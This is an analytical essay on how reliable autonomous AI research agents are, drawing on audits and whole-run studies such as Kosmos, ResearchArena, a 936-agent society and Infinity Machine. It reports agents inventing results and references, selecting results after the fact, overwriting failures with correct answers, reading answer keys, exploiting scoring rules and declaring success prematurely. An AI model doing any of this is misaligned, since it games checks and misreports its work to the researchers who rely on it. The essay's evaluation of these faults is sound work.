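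The developers chose the three reports as representative, and in at least one of the runs they published, Kosmos had help with a known weakness. The instructions for a solar cell dataset warned that Kosmos had previously miscalculated one measure of performance and told it to use the values in a summary table instead. A user with new data wouldn't know which calculations needed such a warning.

### Three hypotheses about radiation

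In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested, independently of Kosmos's developers, three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared the genes Kosmos had picked with random genes, because a hypothesis adds no predictive value if random genes predict the response equally well.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell types, the correlation was −0.40, in the opposite direction to Kosmos's prediction, and 75.6 per cent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but four data points are too few to show that. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of these (75 per cent) give a correlation of at least 0.40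 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance in 2 of the 24. Kosmos's error was to present a finding that its data could not have established.

The next hypothesis was that two genes would predict how breast cancer cells respond. About a third of random genes predicted this as well as the first gene, OGT. The second, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 types of cell, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched it. Nusrat and Nusrat regard this as a well-supported discovery, but they tested CDO1 on the same data in which Kosmos had found it. A search through thousands of genes will always turn up a few that correlate this strongly by chance, so the result needs confirmation in new data.

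Kosmos proposed a 12-gene score to predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse. Given two patients, the score identified the one who relapsed earlier 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fewer than 2 per cent of random sets of 12 genes did as well. But 37 per cent of random sets gave at least as large an estimated difference in risk between patients with high and low scores. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result uncertain.

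They count one success, one uncertain result and one failure. If OGT and CDO1 count as separate claims, two of the four had no support, one was uncertain, and one fitted the data that suggested it. Four claims from one field are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, but they show a kind of error that comparing the report with its files would miss, because the correlations may have matched the code's output exactly.

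### Faults that a finished paper can hide

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, examines two research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, and documents four faults. One is choosing a result after seeing how all the candidates performed. The table gives an example of how each fault could appear in the rice study.

| Fault | Example |
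|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | The agent tests its model of yields only in regions where yields hardly vary |
| Data leakage | The agent tests the model on records that it also used to build it |
| Misuse of a metric | The agent reports the average error when the agronomist needs to know about the worst harvests |
| Selection after the fact | The agent tries 20 definitions of a warm night and reports the one with the largest effect |

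The last fault can produce a false finding from accurate numbers. If warm nights had no effect, each definition would have a 5 per cent chance of giving a result that passes the usual significance test. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The definitions would overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5 per cent. The reported number would come from a real run, so a program that checks where numbers come from would correctly trace it to its source. A reviewer would need to see the other 19 attempts in the log to judge how strong the evidence was.

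Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a recent case from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection the task didn't allow.

Reviews based only on the paper can therefore be much too favourable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares reviews with and without access to the files. Its test system, ResearchArena, let three coding agents choose an idea, run experiments, write a paper and refine it. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers in total. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave the highest scores to those by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. Those papers' average score matched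 that of papers people submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

When reviewing agents could also inspect the files, scores fell sharply. A manual audit found invented results, experiments too small to support their conclusions, and experiments that differed from the plan. Of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, 5 per cent had a mismatch between the paper and the files and 8 per cent had invented references. For Kimi Code, running K2.5, the figures were 77 and 72 per cent. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. This only partly conflicts with the favourable scores, because such conferences reject most submissions, so an average one isn't good enough either.

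The two kinds of review differed in procedure as well as material, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The experiment with auditors of DiscoveryAgent's reports isolates the effect of access better, because the same model found far more altered claims when it could see the records.

### What audits can and cannot establish

These audits give the best available evidence on how reliable finished work is, but neither the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* nor the Kosmos audit tests whether the original data were correct. The rates they report also depend on the tasks. Lee and colleagues chose open problems hard enough to be publishable, and an agent that summarises a few well-known papers would probably make fewer errors.

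None of the audits can show whether a critique loop made the work more or less reliable. In *Into the Unknown*, 114 papers failed the integrity check after the agents had reviewed their own work. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the loop and graded only the final versions, so the reviews could have raised or lowered the number of failures. ResearchArena also had every agent refine its papers.

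The inspected logs don't provide the missing correction and break rates. They show that Claude Opus 4.8 corrected real errors in a later review and that Claude Fable 5 left one in place through several reviews. But the researchers were looking for three kinds of bad behaviour and didn't count how many claims became right or wrong in each round, so the count of lenient checks doesn't measure either rate.

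Comparing runs with more and less reviewing would also be misleading, because the agents decided when to stop. An agent may stop early because its paper is good or because it checks carelessly, and it may continue because the problem is hard. Similarly, papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores, but this relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the problem, because the slower agents were worse on average. The loop also didn't work equally well for every agent. The step that checked whether a submission was complete failed to run far more often for some of the Claude agents than for others.

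A fair test would run the same agent on the same problem several times and randomly choose which runs include a critique loop. The other runs would get the same amount of time to continue the research without being asked to criticise it, because extra time alone might improve a paper. Grading each pre-review draft and the final paper would show which claims the critique corrected and which it made worse.

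## Long runs observed from start to finish

The record of a whole run, with its drafts, reviews and messages, can show whether a reviewer raised a fault and what the author changed in response, which is seldom clear from an audit of the finished paper. It can also include studies that the agent abandoned, which auditors of finished papers never see. Long runs are expensive and their logs take a long time to read, so most studies that observe whole runs follow only a few.

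### Archives that agents share

AgentRxiv, a system from March 2025, gave groups of agents a preprint server where they could upload reports and retrieve one another's. The agents had to develop better ways of prompting a model to solve mathematics problems. Agents with access to earlier reports improved more than isolated ones and raised accuracy by 11.4 per cent relative to the starting method. The system's known failures included invented results. The accuracy score measured the prompting methods, not the reports, so an archive can help its users and still contain false papers.

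*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a community of six agents whose notes outlast them. When an agent leaves, a new one running the same model can take over its name, private notes and records. For its first 20 time steps, the newcomer can't read the community's shared knowledge or talk to the other agents, which may stop it from copying their mistakes early on. But it has its predecessors' notes from the start, and because it runs the same model, it may overlook the same errors in them that its predecessors did.

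*A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026, describes the largest experiment so far. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies (Maier 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Each laboratory was a group of agents with a human operator, who provided the hardware, budget and research topics. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. Most of their experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running code.

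The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, or about 2,000 numbers per study. Such a link is easiest to record as the number is being written. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 claims by Claude Opus 5.5 that their program hadn't certified, they found that the agent had calculated some of the numbers while writing and hadn't saved them anywhere.

Agents audited the society's headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested. This result is much better than the one in *Into the Unknown*, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the society's agents audited one another and chose which claims to test.

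In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. Times Higher Education quotes one that headed its message "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, so agents had less reason to defend a false positive. Only 22.6 per cent of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. There is no count of the false claims that nobody withdrew, so a correction rate can't be calculated.

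### Reading a draft and running its code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

The referees usually read only the text. Maier describes a test in which they reviewed 16 flawed drafts and a corrected version of each. They caught the flaw in 11 drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions, because these openly described the limitation. This result scores 6 out of 100 on the separation measure from the code-review experiments, and with only 16 pairs it could easily be chance. The agent editor wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author who repairs a paper and explains the repair could therefore get the same review as before.

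At one point the referees stopped work because the journal's credit had run out, and the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

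These faults help explain why the audits reproduced every number while other checks found so many problems. If a script overwrites its failures, the output files contain only successes, and a recomputed success rate will match the one in the paper. But the fault is visible in the code, as the missing regions in the rice study are visible in the log.

The editor's warning was specific about where to look, and it prompted another agent to audit its own submission a hundred seconds later. The agent found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

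Poor referees can still raise points worth checking. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran the scripts on the data the authors had deposited.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

In about half of the cases where a referee labeled a criticism major, the conclusion survived the test, so an author who accepted all of these criticisms untested would have given up sound results. Of the 101 criticisms that proved decisive, 24 had been labeled minor. The labels were informative, but running the code was much more informative. These figures count criticisms rather than papers, and several criticisms may concern the same study. They also don't include false conclusions that the referees never questioned.

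Code can't settle every dispute, because some errors were in the interpretation. An experiment that is too small can miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there is no effect. Of 552 abstracts that reported such results, 68 per cent treated them as proof of no effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One study plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The ledger entry for every point on that graph could have been correct even though the interpretation was wrong.

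### Scores from models that read only the text

Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar preprints by people. Two Gemini models rated the papers with authorship hidden. The agents' papers averaged 9.32 out of 10 for how well their claims matched the evidence, compared with 7.23 for the human papers, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents' papers also scored higher on experimental rigour but slightly lower on novelty and significance.

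The high score for claims is hard to reconcile with the overclaiming found in 68 per cent of null-result abstracts and flagged by the agents' own journal in about three quarters of its submissions. The rated papers may have been better than average, but the raters may also have rewarded careful wording. Maier reports that all 21 text-only judging set-ups in the study failed a simple test with scrambled text. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that the agents' claims were accurate.

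The overall advantage in the ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. The other 34 laboratories' papers didn't differ significantly from the human preprints. That suggests the procedure mattered more than the shared archive, although the laboratories may have differed in other ways. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that interaction among agents "was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour".

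The study offers little evidence on how errors spread through a shared memory. Chains of citations between the agents' papers were no deeper than expected by chance, so there were few long series of studies through which a false finding could spread. The archive may still have influenced what agents chose to study. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less.

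### Criticism that the agents did not act on

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed single projects much more closely. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

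The agents debugged their equipment and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had sought reviews throughout. Each could call a separate reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and could submit drafts to outside reviewing tools. The reviewer agent never recommended acceptance, and in its last reviews it raised many of the experts' objections.

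| Project | Expert's criticism | Reviewer agent's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | One measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | Heavy hedging hides what the agent did and found | A 40-line block of hedges argues with imaginary reviewers |
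| Tables | A few failed attempts don't show that no method can work | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
| Tables | The paper repeats earlier work | The result largely confirms what people already expected |

The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both reviewers then criticised this hedging, as the third row of the table shows. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended acceptance of early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although the other reviews were far more negative.

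Neither agent started over. The agent working on tables considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, but its experiments couldn't establish that. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

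Here the reviewer found serious faults and the author left them in place, unlike the lenient self-checking in *Into the Unknown*, where agents approved work they should have questioned. Correction can therefore fail even after a fault is detected, because the author still has to attempt a real repair. Kirgis and colleagues didn't count the faults at each stage, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a critic detects 80 per cent of faults, the author attempts to repair a quarter of those, and half of the attempts succeed. The correction rate is then 10 per cent. A perfect critic would raise it only to 12.5 per cent, while an author that tried to repair every detected fault would raise it to 40 per cent.

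The agents did act on some criticism. After its first review, the personas agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. A later test gave a rival method the same training budget, and the agent reported that the result overturned the paper's headline claim. In the other project, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The lead agents also caught five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and none of these reached a final draft. Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the lead agents to check their subagents' work.

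These are real successes for factual reliability. Adding a caveat can also be the right response if it brings a claim into line with the evidence. But the agents rarely replaced weak evidence with better evidence, which would have meant choosing new data or a new approach. This may explain the contrast with the revision experiments, where agents made more than 90 per cent of the changes users requested. Those changes were edits to a text, which an agent can make without reconsidering the research.

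Another cause, according to Kirgis and colleagues, is that the agents treated all objections as about equally important, even though a few were far more damaging than the many minor ones around them. The researchers disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to let go of an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

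The comparison between reviewers has two weaknesses. It uses the agents' last reviews, so it doesn't show when an agent first found each fault. Both papers were also bad, so the reviewer agent would have to be tested on good papers too to show whether it is discerning or rejects everything.

The team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or place, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for larger experiments. The expert reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers add in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. They recruited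 colleagues with other views and released much of their evidence. Still, their team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, and the main comparison rests on two papers.

### Lost decisions and early claims of success

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with older models. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to outline, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. The agents used a shared folder of files as their long-term memory. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference for work with AI authors, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

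The folder preserved decisions, but the agents didn't always consult it. The coding agent invented new settings for an experiment when the plan already specified them, which made it unclear which conditions had produced a result. It also forgot how its earlier functions worked, which led to mismatched calculations. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files and ignored the original idea and hypotheses, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no reason behind them.

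Trehan and Chopra added a settings file to every task and had the agent write a log at the end of each session. This helped, but as the logs and files multiplied, finding the right one became a problem. A stored correct decision can prevent later errors only if the agent retrieves it when it is needed.

One failed attempt resembles the rice study. The plan was to combine two existing methods and train them together. After 1 per cent of the training steps, the agent ran into time limits and treated the slow training as an error to fix. It rewrote the program with a simpler, more familiar method, so the code ran but no longer tested the original idea.

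Other agents then failed to recognise such results as failures. One reported that its hypothesis was "successfully validated" and that the new method matched the existing one. But the prediction error was zero because the program had only a dummy signal to predict, and the existing method was scoring less than a tenth of its published result. Checking the reported zero against the output file would not have exposed the problem, because the two matched. Someone had to ask why the prediction was perfect.

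Trehan and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate problems they encountered, and the report doesn't measure how often each occurred. The models they used are also well behind current ones. But the pattern in which the experiment changes but the claim doesn't also appears in the 2026 audits.

### A false record caught and a reversed score missed

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a newer system that works on problems whose answers a program can check. In its autonomous mode, one agent chooses an open problem and writes a program, the verifier, to score solutions. Fixed software tests the verifier on examples with known outcomes. A second agent then tries to fool the verifier and checks that the problem is still open. Other agents search for a better solution. Another agent, which never sees the verifier, writes its own program to check the best solution they find.

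The first run looked for a large set of 16-digit binary words that remain distinguishable after any two digits are deleted. The agent that chose the problem cited a 2026 paper in which the largest known set had 215 words. The auditing agent looked beyond papers and found a public leaderboard with sets of up to 223 words. It downloaded the largest set, confirmed it was valid, and rejected the task. Without this check, the system could have rediscovered a public set and reported it as a new record. After the correction, the system found nothing larger than 223 words and stated this in its final report.

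The first agent's work matched its source, so the auditor could find the mistake only by looking elsewhere.

In the second run, the agent tried to improve a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The record for 31 items was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so worse networks got higher scores.

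| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

No check caught this. The software confirmed that the verifier calculated the right values for its test cases, but didn't confirm that better cases scored higher. The auditor assumed the intended order and gave the record a score of 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this differed from the actual score of 0.4545 but didn't work out why. As in Kirgis and colleagues' study, evidence of a fault was available but didn't lead to a repair.

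The mistake didn't affect the outcome, because no agent found a valid network that beat the record. One came close, with a network of 179 comparisons that failed on a single pattern of inputs. If it had worked, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report. A simple test that scored two known networks and confirmed that the better one ranked higher would have caught the mistake. Ganesan had made the same error in an earlier project and plans to add such a test.

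The search agents also exploited scoring rules four times in other projects. In one, the goal was to build the smallest possible model that could add two numbers. An agent "reached one parameter" by rewriting four of the model's five parameters as constants in the code. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or messages before Ganesan discovered it in the scores. A person or model reading these notes could therefore catch, with little effort, some faults that do not show in the score.

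### How much people contributed

A long run can make its agents look more reliable than they were if a person quietly corrected the worst errors. The four studies differ in what people did and how well each study documented it.

| Study | What people did |
|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Chose topics and budgets, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing |
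| Trehan and Chopra | Approved the ideas, stopped most failed experiments and helped to edit the paper |
| Ganesan, autonomous runs | Wrote the goal, and in two of three runs named the table of records to work on |
| Ganesan, other projects | Chose the problems, wrote the verifiers and notes, and rechecked every result |

Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories in the 936-agent study reported how much their own people had intervened, and that nobody fully verified these reports. A few undisclosed human corrections wouldn't change the broad results, such as the referees' poor performance, but they could matter more for the public self-corrections if an operator had prompted some of them.

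Even an open disclosure of human help can be unclear. Trehan and Chopra rated the writing of their accepted paper as at least 95 per cent AI, with people doing only a final check and minor copy-editing. Elsewhere they say that a person and Claude Code edited the paper together in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. Such edits can change little of the text but greatly affect its accuracy. Because a person helped with them, the paper's acceptance can't show whether the agents would have toned down the claims themselves.

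In Ganesan's system, a person also did most of the work of long-term memory. A software fault kept the search agents' first 16 runs out of the memory. After Ganesan fixed it, the system wrote four lessons from those runs, such as not to repeat searches recorded in earlier notes. On practice tasks, the score was 0.927 without the lessons and 0.944 with them, a difference that could be due to chance, and the lessons doubled the cost. On separate test tasks, the score was perfect with or without them. The system rejected the lessons because they cost too much.

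The system's agents therefore made all of its discoveries, including four improvements on published results in quantum information, without any lessons that the system had written for itself. Information passed from one session to the next mainly through a table of earlier measurements, which Ganesan updated by hand.
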